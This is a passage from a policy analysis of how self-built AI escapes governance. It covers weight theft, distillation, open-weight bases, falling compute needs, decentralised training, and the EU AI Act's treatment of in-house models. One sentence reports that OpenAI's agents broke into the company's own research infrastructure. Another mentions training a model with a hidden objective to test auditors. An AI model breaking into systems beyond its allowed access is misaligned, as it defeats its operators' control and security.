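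Model weights are large files, so a company can slow their theft by limiting how fast data leaves the machines that hold them. It can still serve customers, because the text they receive takes up little space. At 10 megabits per second, 2 terabytes of weights would take about 18 days to transfer, compared with 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, which gives the security team time to notice. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced limits of this kind. They help less against an employee who can copy the file onto a drive, so a company also has to restrict who can access the weights.

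There is no well-documented public case of a state stealing a frontier model's weights, though a successful theft might well stay secret. Insiders have taken other secrets. In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted the former Google engineer Linwei Ding of economic espionage for copying documents about the company's AI chips and data-centre software. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into parts of the company's own research infrastructure, which suggests that capable models will make labs harder to defend.

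If a law on developers imposes a duty to secure model weights, that duty can apply even to an organisation that never shares its model or moves the weights. Such an organisation also has good reasons of its own to guard an asset worth hundreds of millions of dollars. But the duty protects the weights from outsiders and does not restrict how the organisation itself uses the model.

### Distillation

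Distillation transfers some of a model's abilities to another model without copying the weights. A builder sends the original model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. The builder needs only the access that a customer has.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI complained about DeepSeek to a House committee that month. In April, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, described industrial-scale distillation campaigns by foreign organisations, mostly based in China. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the developers they accuse, and outsiders cannot check the two companies' account records. However, Anthropic's numbers are plausible for a determined customer.

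These figures also suggest that a builder cannot rely on distillation alone. If each exchange ran to 5,000 tokens, a generous guess, 16 million exchanges would total 80 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion, about 185 times as many. Good answers to hard questions teach a model more than the same amount of ordinary web text, so they can improve its coding or reasoning considerably. But the builder still has to train or download a capable model to start from.

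Sellers can prohibit distillation in their terms, check customers' identities and close suspicious accounts. These rules govern transactions, and they work only while the builder is still querying the seller's model. Closing the builder's account later does not remove what its own model has learned. A developer that keeps its best model in-house protects it from distillation by outsiders, because they cannot query it.

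Distillation also complicates compute thresholds, because a builder can gain abilities produced by someone else's training run. Ansari (2026) observes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that regulators in the EU, the United States and Britain have relied on developers' own compute figures and have no independent way to tell whether a developer has got around a threshold through distillation or fine-tuning.

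### Open-weight starting points

A builder can legally skip most of the training by downloading an open-weight model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months.

Other estimates of the gap are somewhat longer. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, put the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in May 2026, according to Mondaq. In July it judged another, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier. The size of the gap depends on the tests, and an average is a poor guide to any one skill, such as finding weaknesses in software. Even eight months is a short delay for someone who has spent nothing on training.

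If open-weight models trailed closed ones by four months, that would also have weakened export control 4E091. Its threshold rose with the best open-weight model, so a new closed model's weights might have needed a licence for only a few months after release.

How far open-weight models lag behind the frontier depends on what their developers choose to publish. If the leading open-weight developers stopped releasing new models, those who depend on them would steadily fall behind, although nobody could take back the versions they already had.

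### Whether a further-trained model counts as self-built

Many organisations start from one of these models and train it further, as Thomson Reuters did with Alibaba's Qwen. According to Mondaq, the government-backed projects K2 Think in the United Arab Emirates and SEA-LION in Singapore also use Qwen models as a base. South Korea has been stricter, and reportedly dropped the internet company Naver from its national AI programme for using pre-trained components that Naver had not developed independently.

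The Korean standard suits a country that wants to know whether it could build the next model alone. Governance depends more on whether anyone else can still influence the model in use. A model that an organisation trains further and runs on its own chips is self-built in this sense, because the original developer cannot monitor it or switch it off. The organisation still inherits whatever the developer put into the weights, including flaws it may not discover. According to Mondaq, the model also inherits the legal risks of its American or Chinese base.

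The original developer can attach a licence to the weights, but most popular licences impose few conditions. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and change the model and essentially requires only that copies include the licence text. Meta's licence for its Llama models was stricter. It prohibited certain uses and required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission. Meta could sue a company that broke these terms, but it would first have to find out what the company was doing in its own data centre.

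Lawmakers can instead place duties on whoever modifies a model. They then have to decide how much further training turns it into a new one:

- The January 2025 rule kept a modified open-weight model exempt if the additional training took no more than 2 × 10^25 operations, or 25% of the compute needed to match the best open-weight model if that was higher.
- The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 generally treat a modifier as the provider of a new model if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Its duties then cover only the modification.

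The American allowance of 2 × 10^25 operations was generous. Thomson Reuters used 4.6 × 10^23, about a forty-third of it, and would need almost two years to use it all on its 368 B200s at 40% utilisation. Under the European test, the company would count as a provider only if Alibaba had trained the original model with less than 1.4 × 10^24 operations, which is unlikely for a model of that size.

Neither limit measures how much the modification changes what the model will do. A small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, while a much larger amount might only improve its Portuguese. Under a better rule, modifiers would have to test for dangerous changes whenever they alter a powerful base model, however little compute they use. The authorities could only enforce this rule if they knew about the modification, and they would have very little evidence of it if someone downloaded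 the model once and trained it in private.

### The case for and against restricting open weights

The main argument for restricting open weights is that publishing them is irreversible. A company that sells access to a model can close accounts or add a filter if it discovers a dangerous ability, but the publisher of an open-weight model cannot withdraw or change the copies and usually cannot monitor them. Users can also remove the safeguards. Publication gives every builder, including those that export controls are supposed to hold back, a model they might never have been able to train themselves.

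BIS took the risks of open weights seriously but decided in January 2025 that the benefits outweighed them for the time being. Among those who benefited, it mentioned small research groups that study safety and defences against cyberattacks, and small companies that had used open-weight models to build some of the best translation tools. Governments and independent researchers can also examine a published model, as the researchers who found the Blackwell fingerprints did. BIS promised to keep monitoring the risks, which have since grown as models have advanced.

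The strongest practical objection to an American ban on releasing open weights is that it would bind only American developers. Many of the leading open-weight models come from China, and builders everywhere, including in the United States, could still download Qwen or GLM. Unless China adopted a similar rule, the ban would push builders towards Chinese models without denying them much. A ban on using foreign weights would be hard to enforce against an organisation that runs them privately.

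A narrower rule could require developers to test their most powerful models for specific dangers before publishing the weights, and to withhold those that fail. This would keep most of the benefits of open models and apply at the last point when anyone can still prevent the harm. It would need Chinese cooperation to be fully effective, but it would burden American developers much less than a ban. The rule would not cover developers that never publish their weights, so a requirement to test in-house models would need a legal trigger other than publication.

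## Training with less computing power or with scattered hardware

Rules on chips, cloud computing and training compute are all based on the assumption that a frontier model needs a large cluster, usually in one place. This is still true in 2026 for a builder that wants to match the best models, but less so for one that would accept today's abilities in a few years or that lets a smaller model work longer on each task.

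### How fast the compute needed for a given ability falls

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability. If one model takes 10^26 FLOP to train and an equally good one takes a third of that a year later, progress is 3x a year. The gains come from better model designs, training methods and training data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says data may account for most of the gains, and therefore prefers the term "software progress".

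The standard estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which found that the compute needed in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, halved about every 8.4 months for models from 2012 to 2023. People usually round this to 3x a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put the results of many tests on one scale to compare models that had never taken the same test. Epoch AI gives the paper's main estimate as 6x a year, with a range of 2x to 50x across families of models.

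The highest estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI development. To measure how quickly later developers catch up, MIRI researcher Aaron Scher found the least compute any model had used so far to reach each of several test scores, and calculated how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median was 16x a year and a weighted average was about 60x. He forecast 20x for the following year, but thought anything from 2x to 200x was possible.

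Catching up is easier than going first because a follower knows that the goal is achievable and can train on the leading model's answers (distillation). Most organisations that build AI for themselves would be followers, so Scher's question applies well to them, but his method is fragile. A critic in the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* pointed out that the results for individual scores varied absurdly, from about 2x to almost 30,000x a year. The same critic still expected the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model to fall about 13-fold within a year.

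Applied to the worked example, the estimates give very different results. The chip numbers assume H100s at 40% utilisation for 90 days, as before.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Compute after three years (FLOP) | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's run | – | 10^26 | 32,000 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3x | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,190 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6x | 4.6 × 10^23 | 150 |
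| Epoch AI's best guess | 10x | 10^23 | 32 |
| MIRI, median | 16x | 2.4 × 10^22 | 8 |

If the computing power needed for training kept falling 60-fold a year, a single H100 could do the job in two weeks. That is a good reason not to extrapolate very far from a rate based on two years of catching up.

Even the slower rates would matter for regulation. If the compute needed to train an ability falls 3x a year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would drop below the EU's threshold of 10^25 in about 25 months. At 6x a year, it would take about 15 months. The 1,190 H100s in the table still exceed the 758 at which the American rule on remote access applies, but 150 H100s do not.

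Hardware also gets cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that the computing power a given sum buys grows about 1.3x a year, or 2.2x over three years. Together, the two effects would cut the rent for a 10^26 run from about $73 million to about $1.2 million after three years at 3x a year, or $150,000 at 6x. The builder would still pay for staff, data and failed experiments. Thomson Reuters spent almost 90 times as much on the whole project as on chip time for its final run.

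Marin, a project that began at Stanford University, is currently doing a run of this size and publishing its code, data and results during training. The model, its largest, has 535 billion weights but uses only 23 billion of them for each token. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), a Chinese news article, gives the planned compute as about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, on 11 Nvidia systems with 72 chips each, over about three months. If these 792 chips are as fast as B200s, their utilisation is only about 20%, half the figure assumed in the table. A foundation set up by Nvidia's Jensen Huang and his wife donated the computing time, and pretraining was due to finish on 1 December, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026).

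### Why small builders may gain less

The table assumes that improvements reduce the compute needed by the same factor for every builder, but some have their full effect only in large runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. In very small experiments of 10^15 FLOP, a modern transformer needed about a sixth of the compute an LSTM needed for the same result. At 3 × 10^16 FLOP, it needed a twenty-sixth. If the trend continued to 10^23 FLOP, it would need less than 1/20,000.

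Most of that gain came from two changes: the switch to transformers, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Much of the apparently steady progress may therefore come from using a few old inventions at ever larger scale, and a builder that shrinks its training run would lose part of the benefit. Epoch AI calculates that these results amount to a gain of only about 2.2x a year at 10^23 FLOP. At that rate, the worked example would still need about 2,900 H100s after three years.

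But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the figure for 10^23 is a very long extrapolation. They also didn't test the effect of better data, which may help small builders more. Most of the other estimates assume that all developers have equally good methods at any one time. Epoch AI reports Parker Whitfill's criticism that, because of this assumption, true progress could be up to nine times slower than one of them suggests. A rate of several times a year is likely, but the evidence doesn't support a precise number.

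### Why today's frontier model will not be tomorrow's

A builder that reaches today's abilities in 2029 will not have a frontier model, because the leading developers use the same efficiency improvements and also buy more chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about 5x a year, or 125x over three years. If efficiency also improves by 3x a year, or 27x over three years, the largest runs will have 125 × 27 = 3,375 times as much effective compute as today. A builder that keeps its 32,000 H100s will gain only the 27x from efficiency, so its models will improve every year but fall further behind the frontier.

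How reassuring this is depends on the purpose of the rule. Export controls are meant to keep a rival behind, so the gap between the two sides is what matters. Algorithmic progress alone doesn't close that gap if both sides benefit from it. An army three years behind its opponent gains little when its old models become cheap to train.

A rule against a specific danger is different, because a model that can guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon does not become harmless when someone else has a better one. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the MIRI researchers Barnett and Scher doubt that defences will keep up with biological weapons, since these seem much easier to make than to defend against. Software security is a less clear case, because a defender with a stronger model can find and repair weaknesses before an attacker with an older model reaches them.

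The absolute level would also matter if governments agreed to halt frontier training, as MIRI proposes. The largest developers would stop, but researchers could keep finding ways to train with less computing power. For this reason, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that inspectors would have to monitor more and more computing power, or a large share of it from the start.

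Lawmakers who set a compute threshold therefore have reasons both to raise it over time and to lower it. Ansari reports a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP and review it regularly. This makes sense if the law is meant to cover only the leading models, since more and more ordinary ones will pass a fixed threshold. But the threshold has to fall if the law is meant to cover all models above a fixed level of danger. A threshold of 10^26 that fell by 6x a year would reach 4.6 × 10^23 after three years, and academic projects such as Marin would be well above it. Testing what models can do would separate harmless from dangerous ones much better, but regulators would still need a way to choose which models to test.

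### Abilities added after pretraining

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large amount of text. Developers then train it further, increasingly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. This works especially well for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer.

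The extra training can improve a model's abilities a lot relative to the compute it uses. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were equivalent to roughly a 10x gain in efficiency on science and mathematics tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 did better on a range of tests.

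Whether a compute threshold covers reinforcement learning depends on what the law counts. Reinforcement learning is a form of training because it changes the model's weights, but most of the compute may go into generating the attempts the model learns from. The company Prime Intellect further trained its INTELLECT-2 model in 2025 with the help of more than 800 contributing machines. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that generating the attempts took four times as much compute as updating the weights, so a law that counted only the updates would have missed four-fifths of the total.

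Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, doubts that the EU's measure, the "cumulative compute" used for training, captures what makes reasoning models better. He also expects that if larger pretraining runs stopped producing worthwhile gains, more companies would reach the frontier and regulators would no longer have a short list of developers to watch. So far, the largest builders are still planning for large-scale computing. Musk's cluster of 440,000 chips would make little sense if a small one were enough, though such a cluster can also be used for reinforcement learning and for running finished models.

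Training thresholds don't count the compute a model uses when it works on a task. Suppose a model finds a way into a computer system in 10% of its attempts, and it is obvious when an attempt has succeeded. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. By running the model repeatedly, the builder has made it much more effective without further training. In practice the gain is often smaller, because a model tends to fail repeatedly for the same reason, and many tasks have no quick way to check whether an attempt succeeded.

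*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a model that needs 10^26 FLOP of training if it answers in a single attempt, but perhaps only 10^24 if it can make many attempts or reason for longer. The builder pays for the extra computation every time it uses the model, so a company with millions of customers might find this approach more expensive than training a better model once.

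An organisation that builds AI for itself is in a better position to make this trade because it can use all its chips on a few problems that matter to it. The 32,000 H100s in the worked example could run about a thousand copies of a one-trillion-weight model at once.

Regulators could try to govern models in use directly. Ansari examined 20 ways of monitoring, checking or restricting them, and found that large commercial providers already have the basic technology for 15. But these measures depend on the provider's cooperation, and the provider of self-built AI is the builder itself. None of the measures was adequate against a capable state running its own model.

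### How training across distant sites works

In ordinary training, each chip processes part of a batch of text and calculates how the weights should change. The chips then combine their results and update the weights. They repeat this for hundreds of thousands of batches, so they need very fast connections. Epoch AI calculates that a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 would take about 5,000 years to train this way over home internet connections.

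Since 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere have developed a method called DiLoCo that needs far less communication. It works as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on different data for many steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each site calculates how far its weights have moved and sends this difference to the others.
4. All sites apply the average difference to the old weights, and a new round begins with identical copies.

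In its simplest form, the update is:

new weights = old weights − s × (D1 + D2 + … + DM) ÷ M

Here M is the number of sites, D1 is the old weights minus the first site's new weights, and s is the step size. If s is 1, the result is the average of all the copies. Sites that synchronise every 500 steps instead of every step send 1/500 as much data.

The copies of the model diverge between rounds, which makes learning less efficient. Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight reduces performance as much as cutting the compute by a factor of 1.5. If the trend continued, a network of 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a single cluster to reach the same performance.

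Developers can reduce the data further by compressing it. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, divided the differences into blocks of up to 4,096 values and sent only the 64 largest in each, rounded to 2 bits. Each site kept the remainder and added it to later rounds, so the information was delayed rather than lost. This made each message more than 146 times smaller. With 30 steps between messages, the sites sent over 4,000 times less data than in ordinary training. They alternated 20 minutes of training with about 70 seconds of communication, so they spent roughly 94.5% of the time training.

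### The largest public runs

The table compares the main training runs over the internet with Marin, which uses a single cluster. All the compute figures except Marin's use the formula 6 × P × D.

| Model | Year | Weights | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Fraction of a 10^26 run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10^22 | 1/1,700 |
| Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 1/350 |
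| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1/210 |
| Pluralis-8B | 2026 | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 1/3,900 |
| Marin (single cluster) | 2026 | 535 billion, 23 billion per token | 18.75 trillion | 2.7 × 10^24 | 1/37 |

Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 model of similar size. This is a good result for the training method, but Llama 2 came out in 2023, so Covenant-72B is not at the frontier. Each participant was expected to have at least eight B200 chips, well beyond what a home computer has, and on average about 17 participants contributed to each round.

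Pluralis-8B is smaller but relied mostly on consumer graphics cards. *Agora* (2026) reports that 330 machines took part over 40 days, joining and leaving freely. Each machine held only one part of the model, and no participant ever had all the weights. This would be unattractive to an organisation that wants its own private model, but it raises an awkward legal question because laws are usually written for models with an identifiable developer.

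A larger run may have taken place earlier. 0G Labs (2026), a company that sells decentralised computing, says it and China Mobile trained a model with 107 billion weights in July 2025. The size of the run is unknown because the announcement gives neither the number of tokens nor the compute, and a model with many weights can have had very little training.

### How far scattered training could grow

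In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest training runs conducted over the internet had used about a thousand times less compute than frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. The compute used in these runs had grown by about 20x a year since 2020, compared with 5x at the frontier. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Covenant-72B, which appeared three months later, did not continue the trend, since its compute lies within the range Epoch AI gives for the earlier runs.

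Epoch AI expects the obstacle to training on scattered hardware to be access to chips rather than slow connections. The largest volunteer project of its kind, Folding@home, simulates proteins. At its peak it had enough computing power for a training run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, which is twice the EU threshold but well short of the current frontier. A network with as much money behind it as Bitcoin could go much further, but Epoch AI thinks a network of volunteers or small companies is unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

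A network of scattered hardware could pose a problem for rules aimed at a fixed level of danger even if it never reached the frontier. Covenant-72B used about as much compute as the worked example would need after three years of efficiency gains at 6x a year. If the gains were 3x a year, a network would need almost eight times as much compute as Covenant-72B, plus extra to offset the losses from infrequent synchronisation. Rules that rely on monitoring large data centres could then miss a model as capable as today's frontier models.

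Large companies may also spread training across several sites because they cannot get enough electricity at one location. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies' use of several big data centres from community projects that train over the internet. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI describes how a run could use 10 gigawatts across about a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but expects developers to build sites of several gigawatts first.

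Reliability is another reason to train in separate groups, because when every chip has to wait for all the others, one failure can stop the whole run. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a Google team lets groups of chips train independently while a central program collects their updates without waiting for the slowest. In a simulation with 2.4 million chips, 16 such groups did useful work 86% of the time, compared with 40% for a single group. The real experiments used only thousands of chips. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes one in which a model with 12 billion weights, trained across four American regions, matched the quality of a model trained at one site.

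A self-builder with several data centres could use the same methods, but it would need as many chips as at a single site, or slightly more to make up for lost efficiency. Scattering the hardware therefore does little to weaken a rule based on how many chips a company buys or its total compute use. It does weaken a rule based on the size of a single site, unless the law counts linked data centres together, as section 744.24 does.

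## How the EU AI Act treats AI used only by its maker

Only a law that places duties on the developer itself can reach an organisation that owns its chips and keeps its model in-house. The EU's AI Act imposes such duties, but lawmakers modelled it on product-safety law, which normally applies once a product reaches the market. It is unclear how far the Act covers a model that is never put on the market.

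### The two triggers

The Act treats AI models and AI systems separately. A model becomes part of a system when a developer adds other components, such as a user interface. If a bank trains a language model to assess loan applications, the model consists mainly of its weights, while the system also includes the program loan officers use to enter applications and read the results.

AI can come within the Act in two ways. One is "placing on the market", which means first supplying a system or a general-purpose model on the Union market in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The other is "putting into service", which means supplying a system for its first use, either to another organisation or "for own use in the Union".

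| | Placing on the market | Putting into service |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | Triggers the Act | Triggers the Act, even for the developer's own use |
| General-purpose model | Triggers the Act | Not mentioned |

Most of the uncertainty about self-built AI comes from the missing entry for models, because systems and models carry different duties. A system's duties depend mainly on its use. They are heavy for high-risk uses such as recruitment, but most systems have none. The European Commission's FAQ on the Act cites an estimate that 85% of systems fall into this group, dating from when it was preparing the proposal.

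The EU AI Act bases the duties for a general-purpose model on the model itself, and for the most advanced models these include testing for large-scale dangers. The Act could therefore cover an in-house system that writes software yet impose almost no duties on its maker, unless the model inside the system also counts as placed on the market.

### Four routes to covering internal use

*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) finds four ways to read Article 2(1), which defines the Act's scope, as covering AI used only by its developer. Matteo Pistillo works at Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive the people who test them.

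1. The developer puts a system into service. A developer that makes a system available to its own staff in the EU supplies it "for own use", and the Act's definition of an AI system does not distinguish between internal and external users. It makes no difference where the developer has its headquarters.
2. The developer places a system on the market. Pistillo argues that a "commercial activity" need not be a sale. The Commission's general guide to product rules defines it as providing goods in a business-related context, and another EU regulation includes use in a trader's own business.
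3. The organisation is a deployer in the Union. A developer qualifies as one when it uses its own system. The European staff of a foreign company could also qualify if they use a coding assistant that the company built at its headquarters.
4. Someone uses the system's output in the Union. A company might run a research system abroad, for example, and send the results to its European office.

"Putting into service" is the most convincing of the four routes because its definition expressly includes own use. "Placing on the market" relies on a more strained reading, and Pistillo concedes that this reading would leave little difference between the Act's two triggers. But it is the only route that could cover a general-purpose model directly, because the others concern systems. The Commission notes that the provisions on general-purpose models regulate only providers, so an organisation that only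 uses a model has no duties under them.

### Whether an in-house model counts as placed on the market

A developer can argue that lawmakers left in-house models out on purpose, because the Act refers to "putting into service" for AI systems but not for general-purpose models. Article 3(63) supports this argument because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market.

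Pistillo bases his main reply on Recital 97. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, and courts use them to interpret its articles but not to override them. His argument has four steps:

1. An in-house model needs tools and permissions to do useful work. If it is to automate AI research, for example, it needs access to the company's code and computing power.
2. By adding these, the developer integrates the model into an AI system.
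3. The developer puts that system into service when it makes it available to its staff.
4. Under Recital 97, a model that its developer has integrated into its own system "should be considered to be placed on the market" once the developer puts the system into service.

On this reading, the Act covers every in-house model except those that nobody has built into a working system. Pistillo adds that, on the opposite reading, the Act would perversely apply to in-house systems that contain weaker, specialised models but not to those that contain the most capable ones.

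However, another sentence in Recital 97 weakens his argument. It exempts a developer "in any case" from the duties for models when the developer uses its own model for purely internal processes. These processes must not be essential for providing a product or service to third parties, or affect the rights of natural persons (human beings, not companies). The words "in any case" suggest that the exemption holds even after the developer has integrated the model into a system. Pistillo quotes the recital's sentence in a footnote but does not reconcile it with his four steps.

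The European Commission considers internal use of a general-purpose model to be placing it on the market "at least" if the use is essential for providing a product or service to third parties in the Union, or if it affects the rights of people there. This follows from the Act's recital on internal use, which exempts a developer only if neither condition is met. The words "at least" leave the Commission free to cover more cases later. However, the Commission's view does not bind the courts, and the EU's Court of Justice would have the final say.

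The Commission's test is hard to apply to borderline cases. A model that summarises a bank's internal meetings is probably exempt, and one that decides on loans is not. If a model writes software for the bank's payment app, its status depends on whether the model is essential to the app or merely a cheaper way to produce code that human programmers could have written. The bank has to make this judgement first, and it has an interest in the outcome.

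### Exemptions for science and for work before release

Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that an organisation develops and puts into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". An AI company might claim this exemption for a model that it uses only to invent better models.

Pistillo thinks such a claim should usually fail, because Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research. The Act defines neither term, so he borrows from EU chemicals law. There, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and involves less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research is done to develop a product or scale up its production.

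If applied to AI, the exemption would cover a small model that researchers train to have a hidden objective so that they can test whether auditors find it, but not a model that looks for ways to use a company's chips more efficiently.

Pistillo acknowledges the comparison has limits. Some pure science is enormous, such as the work at the Large Hadron Collider, and EU data-protection law counts applied and privately funded research as scientific. A project's purpose can also change. A model might produce a new way for AI to learn, which the company then builds into its next product. Still, a company that also uses the model to write its commercial software would find the exemption hard to claim because of the word "sole".

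According to the European Commission's *Guidelines implementing AI Act*, stakeholders have asked for more detail on the research exemptions, particularly for pre-clinical research and medical products. AI companies that use models to build successor models also need more detail on these exemptions.

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that take place before a developer places a system or model on the market or puts it into service. A developer that never releases anything might argue that all its work is exempt. Pistillo replies that "putting into service" includes the developer's own use, so the exemption ends when the developer deploys the system internally. He is probably right about systems, since Recital 25 confirms that the Act applies once a system that results from research is put into service.

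Article 2(8) exempts testing from the Act. A developer with no model on the market could plausibly claim this exemption for tests like those that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

The European Commission treats everything that a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as a single model. If a company sells one version in the EU, its duties under the Act also cover unreleased versions from the same run, because they belong to a model that is already on the market. This rule doesn't bring a company under the Act if it has never sold any version.

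### The 10^25 threshold and the duty to notify

The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those that could do serious damage across the Union, for example to public health or security. The Act presumes a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold if it is as capable as the most advanced models.

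A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold or of knowing that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate total compute before a large pre-training run begins. In the worked example, the run of 10^26 FLOP would pass the threshold on about the ninth of its 90 days. The builder would know this from its plan, so it would have to notify no later than the end of the second week. The Commission would then have about eleven weeks to ask questions before training ended.

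The estimate has to include the compute the provider uses to generate synthetic training data, unless the data are publicly accessible. This rule probably also covers the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning. The provider does not have to count the compute used to train another model that generated the data, so distillation remains a way to stay below the threshold.

Slaughter and May also point out that only general-purpose models can count as posing systemic risk, so a specialised model that finds security weaknesses in critical software would fall outside these rules however dangerous it was. An organisation that builds AI for one purpose of its own might well train such a model.

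A provider can contest the classification by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Safeguards are generally not grounds for contesting it, because the Commission regards them as ways of managing a risk that the model still poses. An organisation that builds a model for its own use therefore could not avoid the classification just by keeping the model on a well-guarded internal network.

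All this assumes that the organisation is a provider. On the Commission's reading, an organisation that plans to use the model only for internal processes that meet both conditions in Recital 97 has no duty to notify, even if training the model takes 10^26 FLOP. The Commission then receives no notification that it could use to check whether the organisation applied the conditions correctly.

### What the Code of Practice requires during development

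Providers of models with systemic risk must test their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model weights and hardware against theft. According to the European Commission's explanation of its new powers, most of the relevant providers have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of detailed measures for meeting these duties.

The Code's chapter on safety applies from early in a model's life. Based on the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a signatory that trains a new frontier model has to do the following:

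1. It writes a framework that explains how it will assess and reduce systemic risks. It has to confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, then receives an unredacted copy within five business days.
2. It defines points at which it will run further tests. These can depend on time, training compute or development milestones, or on the tools and permissions the model receives.
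3. It sets levels of risk in advance, including at least one that none of its models has yet reached, and decides which risks are acceptable.
4. It continues with development or use only if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must restrict the model, improve its safeguards or take other corrective action, and then assess the risks again.

Testing a model after it receives new tools suits internal use, because a company might first let a model read its code and later let it start training runs, without ever releasing a new version. The Code also lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk. Pistillo notes that signatories have to describe how they use a model to develop other models and how they plan to improve it over the next six months.

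Signatories provide these descriptions in a Model Report, which they must submit to the AI Office when they place a model on the market. Kwon and Casper therefore expect the AI Office to receive little about purely internal models beyond the general framework and reports of serious incidents. If internal use counts as placing a model on the market, however, signatories should have to submit the full report for internal models too. Under the Commission's test, the bank that uses its own model to decide on loans would have to submit one if it signed the Code, but a laboratory that uses its model only for research might not.

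The Code also lets each company decide how much risk to accept. A company might accept more risk when only its own employees use the AI than when the public does, although trust in employees would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Through the AI Office, it can request documents, get access to a model to test it and order the provider to reduce risks, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a bank with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

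These powers would let the AI Office examine an in-house model thoroughly if it knew the model existed. In the year before enforcement began, the office relied on information from providers and technical discussions with them. Those providers had already come forward, and most had products to sell. An organisation that has concluded it is exempt has no reason to contact the office.

The Commission's clearest statement on internal models is the short answer in its frequently asked questions. It does not say there when an internal process is "essential", or whether using a model to develop a company's next product counts as essential. Lawmakers could avoid much of this difficulty by requiring every developer in the Union to notify the Commission of any training run above the threshold, whatever the model's intended use. The Commission could then check a claim to an exemption before the developer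 relied on it.

### A bank that decides on loans with its own model

The German bank from the earlier examples trains a general-purpose model with 10^26 FLOP on its own 32,000 H100s and builds it into a system for deciding on personal loans.

The Act covers an AI system that a bank builds and puts into service for its own use, and it lists assessing individuals' creditworthiness as a high-risk use. The European Commission explains that the bank must assess whether such a system meets the Act's requirements before using it, and must register it in an EU database. The bank must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights and report the results to a national authority. Applicants have a right to know that the bank uses AI in the decision and can ask for an explanation. These rules start on 2 December 2027, according to William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification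 of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), which takes the date from the Commission's draft guidelines. They would not apply to a system that assesses only companies.

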